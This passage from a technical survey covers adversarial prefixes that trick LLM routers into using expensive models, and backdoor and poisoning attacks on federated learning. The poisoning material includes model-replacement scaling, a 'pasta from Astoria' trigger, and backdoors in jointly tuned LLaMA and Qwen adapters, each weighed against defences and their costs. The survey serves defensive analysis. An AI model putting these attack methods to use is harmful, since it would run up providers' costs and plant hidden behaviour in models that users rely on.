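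The tenfold increase in delay depends heavily on the number of pictures per second. At 30 pictures a second instead of 50, the same attack multiplied the delay by only 1.6. The simulation also has a single server, whereas many cloud services can add servers when demand rises. An attack on such a service would probably raise the provider's costs rather than cause a long queue.

### Routers between small and large language models

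A service with a small and a large language model often uses a router, a program that scores each question for difficulty and sends it to the large model if the score reaches a threshold. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found in *Rerouting LLM Routers* that a short prefix of odd-looking words can raise a question's score enough to send it to the large model. A search program finds the prefix by swapping words and keeping the version that scores highest. The search runs without any question attached, so the attacker can put the same prefix in front of every question. Asking the router to treat a question as complex didn't work well.

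The four public routers tested were set to send about half of ordinary questions to the large model. Prefixes made with access to the target router moved 73% to 100% of the remaining questions to the large model, depending on the router and the kind of question. Prefixes made on a different router moved 16% to 82% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU.

They also tried 40 of these prefixes on commercial routers, using 72 open-ended questions. These tests date from late 2024, so the services may have changed since then.

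| Service | Already sent to the stronger model | Other questions moved up | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unify | 49% | 79–91% | $0.13 → about $0.22 |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15–21% | – |
| OpenRouter | 4% | All, with 9 of the 40 prefixes | $0.03 → $0.25 with those prefixes |

An attacker could try several prefixes on OpenRouter and keep one that works, so the eightfold increase is more informative than an average over all 40. NotDiamond resisted better, partly because it already sends most questions to the expensive model. This leaves fewer questions for an attack to redirect, but it also means the router saves less money.

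The prefixes rarely made the answers worse, because they had little effect on the language models. When the large model was much better than the small one, the answers improved. With GPT-4 as the large model, the share of correct answers to school mathematics problems rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. Ordinary customers therefore also have a motive for the attack, since someone who pays a low flat price per question can get the expensive model's answers every time.

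A year later, the same public routers were still easy to manipulate. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, paired a small model on their own hardware with GPT-4o in the cloud. On mathematics problems, an attacker who could see the router's scores diverted to GPT-4o 86% to 99% of the questions that would have gone to the small model. A second attacker, who had a language model summarise what hard questions have in common and then write prefixes, diverted 41% to 90%. The researchers describe this second attacker as knowing nothing about the router, but they used the four routers under test to help choose the hard questions, so a real outsider might do worse. Inside one router, easy questions with a prefix produced internal values close to those of hard questions, which explains why the router misjudged them.

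For these cost attacks, Wenhui Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker intercepts other people's questions and adds the prefix to them. Authenticated connections should stop such an attacker, but not a customer who adds the prefix to their own questions.

In a cascade, unlike a router, the small model answers first and a second program decides whether the answer is good enough. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) describes an attack that optimises added text against the small model and that program together.

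### Limits on upward traffic

A provider can cap the number of requests that each device or account sends to the cloud. In the design by Gu and colleagues, each account can save up to 5 cloud requests and regains them at 0.69 per second, so at most 5 + 0.69W of its requests reach the cloud in W seconds. When the allowance runs out, the user receives the answer the device has already computed. The limit works even if altered pictures go undetected.

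The refill rate is 1.5 times what an average user needs, so most people rarely notice the limit. But a camera facing a dark street that produces one doubtful picture every second would have about 31% of its requests refused. On unaltered pictures, sending 46% to the cloud raised overall accuracy from 74.25% to 89.83%, so refusing a picture that needs the cloud lowers its chance of a correct answer by about 34 percentage points on average.

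Attackers can weaken these limits by using more accounts, as they can with limits on queries. When attackers spread the same number of cloud requests over 250 accounts instead of 25, every account stayed below its limit and the delays returned. Gu and colleagues therefore gave logged-in customers priority and set a shared cap on all anonymous users. This cut the 99th-percentile delay for honest requests to 85 milliseconds, but the server rejected 52.1% of the cloud requests from honest anonymous users. They estimate that accuracy for all honest users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. Nearly all of that loss would fall on the anonymous half, whose accuracy would drop by about 8 points. A looser cap rejected only 3% of honest anonymous users' cloud requests, but the 99th-percentile delay rose again to about 1.5 seconds.

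For language models, Shafran and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold for each user so that a steady share of their questions goes to the large model. A student who asks only hard mathematics questions would then have many of them sent to the small model. In Wenhui Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o solved 58% of such problems and the small model 14%, so a student limited to GPT-4o for half of them could expect about 36% to be solved. The provider also can't set a fair threshold for a new account because it has no history.

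### Other defences and their cost to honest users

A router can ignore the user's wording. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends routing by information that the application controls, such as the type of task and the customer's account tier, which a prefix can't change. But questions typed into the same form can differ greatly in difficulty, and a hard one would go to the small model if the form counts as an easy task. The paper reports no test of this proposal, so it isn't clear how much it would reduce accuracy or how much money it would cost.

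Filters look for unusual text. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and random-looking prefixes score high. In one test by Shafran and colleagues, a perplexity filter caught 97% of altered mathematics questions and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. They then searched for prefixes that also had normal perplexity, and the same filter caught none. These prefixes still moved at least half of the small model's questions to the large one. Honest users whose questions contain code or rare names might trigger such a filter more often, and they would get worse answers if it sent flagged questions to the small model. Rewriting every question with another language model might remove the prefix, but it adds a model call and can change the question's meaning.

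Image filters failed in much the same way. Gu and colleagues tested 12 settings, including JPEG compression, added noise and smoothing. When the attack was adapted to the filter, the device sent at least 99.8% of pictures to the cloud. The filters also blurred or distorted ordinary pictures, which made more of them doubtful.

| Defence | Result against the attack | Cost to honest users |
| --- | --- | --- |
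| Limit per account | Works against a few busy accounts, fails against many quiet ones | Users with many hard inputs get the device's answer for some of them |
| Shared cap on anonymous users | Keeps delays short | About half of their cloud requests refused during an attack |
| Routing by task and account | Untested | Hard questions in an easy category get the small model |
| Perplexity filter | Caught 97%, then none after the attacker adapted | 3% of ordinary questions flagged |
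| Image filters | At least 99.8% of pictures still sent up | Device accuracy up to 6.1 points lower, up to 7.5 points more pictures sent up |
| Training on DeepSloth | Efficacy of 0.44 instead of 0.01 | Accuracy falls from 89% to 72% |

A provider could also charge customers according to which model answers. Customers would then gain nothing by tricking the router into using the expensive model, and those with hard questions would pay more instead of getting worse answers. This pricing wouldn't stop an attacker who wants to run up somebody else's bill or fill a shared queue, so the provider would still need limits.

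## Poisoning a model trained jointly by many devices

In federated learning, phones and other devices jointly train a model that they all use. A false update sent during training can change everyone's model, whereas false features sent during inference mislead only one server or a few nearby cars while the attack lasts. A backdoor planted through such an update works as soon as the server combines the updates, unlike one that stays inactive until the model is quantized.

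### One round of federated averaging

At the start of a round, a server chooses m of the n registered devices at random and sends them the current model G. Each chosen device i trains the model further on its own data, arrives at a local model Lᵢ and returns the difference, Lᵢ − G. The server then computes the new joint model:

G′ = G + (η/n) · Σᵢ (Lᵢ − G)

The global learning rate η controls how much the model changes. If η = n/m, the new model is the average of the m local models. With 100 devices in the round, each local model then has a weight of 1/100.

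For example, one number in the model might currently be 0.50. Honest devices report changes to it between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on their owners' data. If the changes average 0.01, the new value is 0.51.

### Replacing the model with a single update

Suppose an attacker controls one of the 100 devices and wants to raise the number from 0.50 to 0.80. If the device reports a change of 0.30 and the other 99 changes cancel out, the number rises by only 0.003. The attacker therefore reports a change of 30, which becomes 0.30 after the server divides it by 100.

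Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, called this model replacement. The attacker trains a complete model X that does the normal job well and also contains a backdoor, then sends

(n/η) · (X − G)

Substituting this into the averaging formula gives G′ ≈ X, provided that the honest devices' changes roughly cancel. They cancel best near the end of training, when the devices have already learned what they have in common and their updates mostly reflect what is particular to each device.

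Such a large update is easy to restrict. If u is an update, ‖u‖ its total size and S the permitted maximum, the server can replace u with

u′ = u · min(1, S/‖u‖)

With S = 0.5, the reported change of 30 shrinks to 0.5 and moves the average by 0.005, a sixtieth of what the attacker wanted. To get the full effect, the attacker would need to control 60 devices in the same round, or have 60 rounds in which honest devices didn't undo the change.

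### The next-word experiment

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on a program that suggests the next word, as a phone keyboard does. They treated 83,293 Reddit users as separate devices, each with 150 to 500 posts, and chose 100 per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a sentence with a particular word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". The attacker's device put this sentence at the end of ordinary text, trained the model to predict only the last word, and used a tenth of the usual learning rate to stay close to the current model. It then multiplied its update by 100.

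After one such update in one round, the joint model suggested the attacker's word almost 100% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary text was unaffected. The backdoor faded as honest updates arrived, but even a fairly poor one remained effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors triggered by rare sentences lasted longer. Most of the model's weights describe individual words, and a phone updates only those for words its owner has used, so honest phones seldom changed the weights behind a rare sentence.

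An attacker who controlled 8 users, about 0.01% of the total, achieved an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. An attacker who could alter the training data on some phones, but not their updates, would have needed many more users. The paper's introduction gives the number as 400, while its results section gives 2.5% of users, or about 2,100.

In these results, the server did not limit the size of the updates. In another test, the server limited the size of the updates from 1,000 devices per round and added random noise to their average. The backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 50 of those devices. Limits and noise strong enough to stop it also made the model much worse at its ordinary task.

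An attacker can choose a backdoor that needs a smaller update. Training the model to predict "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is" took an update of size 53.3, but replacing "is" with the rarer "tastes" cut this to 26.7. *BackFed* (2025), a set of standard tests for such attacks, still uses the version with "tastes".

### One bad device or one bad edge server

*Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposes an arrangement in which edge servers combine the updates of nearby devices and the cloud combines the results. Training takes less time and the devices use less energy than if they sent every update directly to the cloud.

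Suppose 10 edge servers each average the updates of 100 devices, and the cloud averages the 10 results. Each device then contributes 1/1,000 of the final average, so an attacker who controls one device has to multiply its update by about 1,000 to offset the averaging. An attacker who controls an edge server has to multiply by only 10, because the server contributes 1/10. This attacker can also discard the updates from the server's honest devices, and so has as much influence as 100 dishonest devices acting together.

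The cloud needs a stricter limit on the size of edge servers' updates than edge servers need on the size of devices' updates. If an edge server averaged updates from 100 devices and those updates pointed in independent directions, the average would be only a tenth as large as a typical device's update. If the cloud then applied the devices' limit to edge servers, a malicious server could send an update about ten times as large as an honest server's.

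The most direct test found that malicious edge servers did little damage. *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning* (Alqattan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 devices under 20 edge servers. When 10 of the servers reversed the signs of the numbers they sent, the error rate rose by at most 0.4% on two simple image datasets and by 3% to 4% on CIFAR-10.

This is hard to reconcile with the averaging formula. If 10 of 20 equally weighted servers send roughly the same updates as the other 10 but with opposite signs, the average is close to zero and the model learns almost nothing. The reversed updates must have counted for much less than half of the total. The servers that sent them also didn't enlarge them or try to plant a backdoor, so the test is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

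Backdoors planted by malicious devices succeeded least often when devices reported straight to the cloud, more often with one layer of edge servers, and most often with two. Placing the malicious devices where two edge servers' areas overlapped made the attack more successful still, because both servers could use their updates. But the servers closest to the devices combined updates 20 times without edge servers, 40 times with one layer and 120 times with two. Some of the difference may therefore come from longer training, which gave the attacker more opportunities.

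*SHFL* (Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2024) divides the defence between the edge servers and the cloud. Each edge server measures how far each device's model is from the joint model and excludes the most distant ones. With 10 devices and an estimated 3 attackers, the server drops 3 and picks at random from the other 7. The cloud then gives more weight to edge servers whose models are closer to the joint model and were trained on more data.

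They report accuracy losses up to 31% smaller than with existing methods. But their design assumes that only devices are malicious. A malicious edge server could skip the filter, keep its model close enough to look trustworthy, and overstate how much data it has if the cloud relies on the figure it reports.

### Median-type rules and their effect on unusual users

A server can also use a rule that large values hardly influence, such as the median. The median weakened attacks on the features that cars share. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared several such rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 devices whose data differed. The table shows the accuracy without an attack.

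| Rule | How the server combines the updates | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | Averages all of them | 86.6% |
| Size limit | Shrinks large updates, then averages | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values for each weight, then averages | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | Averages a set of updates that lie close to one another | 86.2% |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | 84.2% |
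| Krum | Uses only the update closest to its neighbours | 46.9% |
| Sign vote | Moves each weight in the direction that most devices chose | 35.1% |

Using the median can filter out updates from unusual users as well as attackers. If 5 of 100 phone owners use a certain word, the other 95 phones send no change to that word's weights, so the median change is zero and the keyboard never learns the word. In the Reddit experiment, using the median lowered ordinary accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing these rules, addresses the problem by smoothing the updates before applying the main rule.

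Krum even helps a careful attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that honest updates are widely scattered, so a backdoored model close to the current joint model can easily be the one with the nearest neighbours, which is the one Krum selects. The server then adopts it as the new joint model, so the attacker doesn't need to enlarge its update.

A middle tier of edge servers can also make median-type rules easier to defeat if the attacker can choose where to place devices. If the cloud took the median of the updates from all 1,000 devices, an attacker would need 501 devices to control the median. If each of 10 edge servers takes the median of its 100 devices and the cloud takes the median of the 10 results, the attacker needs only 306 devices, with 51 on each of 6 servers.

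Researchers continue to propose new aggregation rules, but often test them against fairly weak attackers. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) scores each update by comparing it with the median. In its main experiments, every device takes part in every round, although it also tests random selection. Its stealthy attacker keeps changes small but doesn't coordinate with others or adapt to the defence.

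### Asking other devices to test an update

The server has no private data to test updates on, but the devices do. In *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019), the server averages small groups of updates into trial models and sends each one to several other devices. Those devices test the model on their own data and report only yes or no for each class, depending on whether the model classifies examples correctly, so a malicious device can't outvote the others by sending a huge score. The server takes a majority vote and gives suspicious groups less weight.

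With 100 updates in groups of ten and five testers per group, the devices download 50 trial models. Testing every update separately would take 500 downloads. An honest device in a bad group loses influence along with the attacker, but the server forms new random groups each round.

The method is best at catching errors that affect a whole class. If a backdoor makes the model classify green cars as birds, testers can notice only if they have pictures of green cars, and even then they may miss a few errors among many correctly classified cars. A trigger such as a rare sentence is even harder to catch, because probably none of the testers has ever typed it.

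### How many devices an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that much of the earlier research exaggerates the danger because it assumes that attackers control 20% to 50% of the devices. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. The researchers consider at most 0.1% realistic for attackers who alter training data and 0.01% for those who break into devices and alter the model updates directly.

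The paper covers only attacks that lower the model's overall accuracy, without adding a backdoor. A competitor might want this, and a drop of a few points is hard to notice because the provider doesn't know how accurate the model would have been without the attack. The table gives the accuracy reported in the paper's introduction for a server that uses the plain average. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records.

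| Data | No attack | Altered data, 0.1% of devices | Altered updates, 0.01% of devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

For FEMNIST, the detailed results do not match the introduction. They show a loss of about 5 points for altered data and only 2 for altered updates. If the introduction is right, the plain average is not as "highly robust" as the paper claims, because a loss of 10 points would be serious in a real product.

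The plain average survives mainly because the server rarely selects an attacker. With 50 devices per round and 0.01% of them malicious, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. But Shejwalkar and colleagues note that real systems may select up to 5,000 devices per round, and they acknowledge that larger rounds make this attack stronger. At that size, 39% of rounds would include an attacker, and a single enormous update is enough to ruin a plain average.

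Their case for simple defences is much better. They built stronger attacks for the purpose, which first train a model to make more errors and then look for the scale γ that maximizes

‖average(honest updates) − A(γu, honest updates)‖

where u is the malicious update and A is the server's rule. With a size limit, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, the loss was at most 1 point on all three data sets at the realistic shares. It stayed below 1 point in most tests even with 1% of devices malicious. After 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious, a size limit alone lost less than 5 points and the other two rules lost nothing. Limiting how much data each device may contribute also worked well against altered data.

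The size limit is attractive because it takes no more computation than averaging the updates. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, so a round with 5,000 devices requires 12.5 million comparisons. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, real applications still used only the plain average in 2021.

Their estimates of the attacker's share depend on the size of the service. At their assumed price of $25 per phone, 0.01% of a billion phones costs $2.5 million, and the attacker also has to evade malware scanners and keep up with changes to the app. They point out that someone with that many hacked phones could earn more by stealing passwords. But for an app with 100,000 users, 0.01% is ten phones, which cost $250. The eight devices in the Reddit experiment would have cost $200.

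Device attestation makes such phones harder to use. The phone's hardware or operating system proves to the server that the phone is genuine and runs unmodified software, much as a cloud server can prove its software to a phone. Android's SafetyNet was one such service. Attestation should exclude simulated phones and altered training programs, but an attacker can still type false text into a genuine keyboard, although this requires far more devices, as the Reddit experiment showed. Bagdasaryan and colleagues doubted that the devices' own security could exclude every malicious participant among thousands.

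The small accuracy losses reported in *Back to the Drawing Board* also don't rule out backdoors. The eight Reddit users were 0.01% of participants, a share the paper calls realistic, and they planted a backdoor without reducing ordinary accuracy. The server took a plain average of the updates, however, and a limit on update size would have made the attack much harder. Neither study tested whether 0.01% of devices could slowly build up a backdoor under such a limit over thousands of rounds.

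Rules that limit each device's influence still need testing, as a later attack on ranking-based federated learning shows. In this method, devices send a ranking of the network's connections instead of numerical updates, and the server combines the rankings by vote, so no device can enlarge its vote. The attack in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) concentrates on the most vulnerable connections, which the title calls "edges" (they are not edge servers). The paper reports an overall attack impact of 53.23%, 3.7 times that of earlier methods. This figure measures the damage that malicious devices can do but does not measure how many of them an attacker could realistically obtain.

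### Jointly tuned language models

Recent work uses federated learning to fine-tune large language models. According to *ProtegoFed* (2026), participants usually exchange only LoRA adapters. *FedGraph* (2026) points out that a malicious participant can choose the trigger, the share of poisoned examples, the training method and the update to submit. It describes the effect of backdoors in this setting as underexplored and proposes a new way of combining updates as a defence.

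The percentages that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic may not apply here. Few phones can train a model with 8 billion weights, so the participants are more likely to be organisations. If ten hospitals tune a model together, each has a tenth of the influence, as much as an edge server in the earlier example. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered attacks on updates unlikely in such groups, because the members sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their systems. But a hospital could still train on poisoned text without knowing it. In *ProtegoFed*, honest participants work together to find poisoned examples scattered among participants' data, because one participant's data may not be enough to find them.

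The server that combines the updates can also be the attacker. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes an attack that plants backdoors in jointly tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B without access to the participants' data. The attack uses gradient inversion, which reconstructs training examples from updates. It worked across all the training schedules tested, but was noticeably harder with smaller adapters, especially for LLaMA.

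Even the smaller adapters in that test had rank 512, so they would store 32 times as many numbers as a rank-16 adapter for the same layer. If the trend continues at lower ranks, the small adapters in common use would resist this attack better, but they would probably also learn less from the honest participants.

### Secure aggregation hides good and bad updates alike

Because updates can reveal training data, many designs prevent the server from seeing individual updates. In secure aggregation, devices add random numbers to their updates, and these numbers cancel in the total. Suppose phones A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and 4, and each pair agrees on a secret number: 20 for A and B, −6 for A and C, and 11 for B and C. One phone in each pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

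| Phone | Calculation | What the server sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 + 20 − 6 | 17 |
| B | 5 − 20 + 11 | −4 |
| C | 4 + 6 − 11 | −1 |
| Total | 3 + 5 + 4 | 12 |

With secure aggregation, the server learns only the total of the phones' updates. Real systems use arithmetic that makes the masked numbers look completely random, and they can handle phones that drop out. But because the server can't see individual updates, it can no longer limit their size, take their median or exclude a suspicious phone. The total may not reveal the attack either, because in model replacement the attacker scales the malicious update so that the average is a normal-looking model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore concluded that secure aggregation makes their attack easier.

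One solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify a statement without seeing the data behind it. For example, a phone could prove that its hidden update is below the size limit. *ByzSFL* (2025) uses such proofs to check the weight that each update gets in the total. The paper reports that its system runs 100 times faster than earlier systems that combine secure and robust aggregation. The system divides the work between two servers, which presumably must not share the data they hold with each other.

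Another solution is to prevent large updates by having each device send only "up" or "down" for each weight, so that a change of 30 counts as one vote, just like a change of 0.01. *TIERSECAGG* (2026) builds secure aggregation for such votes in systems with edge servers. Ordinary secure aggregation would reveal the exact vote count, but the server needs only the winner. *TIERSECAGG* therefore protects the links from device to edge server and from edge server to cloud separately, and it checks whether an edge server has made up its report. The weakness is accuracy, since voting scored only 35.1% in the comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, although that test had no edge servers.

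Edge servers also allow a simpler compromise between privacy and inspection. Each one can securely add up the updates of its 100 devices and pass the total to the cloud, which inspects 10 totals without seeing any single device's update. But if the edge server can't limit individual updates, one device can control its server's total by multiplying its own update by 100. That device has as much influence as a malicious edge server, and only the cloud's limit on each total restrains it.

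### Where each defence has to run

An attacker who controls a device can remove any check that runs in its ordinary software, so the machine that receives the updates has to enforce the size limit. This is normally the edge server for updates from devices and the cloud for updates from edge servers.

| Defence | Where it runs | With secure aggregation | What can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
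| Size limit on devices | Edge server, or the cloud if there is none | Each device has to prove its update's size | Small changes from many devices or over many rounds |
| Size limit on edge servers | Cloud | Works on each server's total | A bad server's normal share of the result |
| Median-type rule for devices | Edge server, or the cloud if there is none | Needs a special protocol | Backdoored updates that resemble honest ones |
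| Tests on private data | Other end devices, with a server to count the votes | Can work on group totals | Triggers that the testers' data don't contain |
| Attestation | The device's protected hardware or system, with a check by the server | Unaffected | False data typed into genuine software |
| Neural Cleanse | Cloud, before it sends out the model | Unaffected | Triggers in text, and redesigned image patterns |

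Alqattan and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse greatly reduced the success of image backdoors regardless of the number of tiers. It is one of the few defences that need only the finished model, so the cloud can use it even if an edge server has skipped its own checks.

The server's checks don't help if the cloud itself is dishonest, because it can change the model after combining the updates. Devices could test each new model on their own data before using it, but their tests, like the server's, could miss backdoors that only rare inputs activate. Devices could also require the cloud to prove, by attestation, that it runs published aggregation software. This would protect them as long as nobody has tampered with the cloud's hardware.
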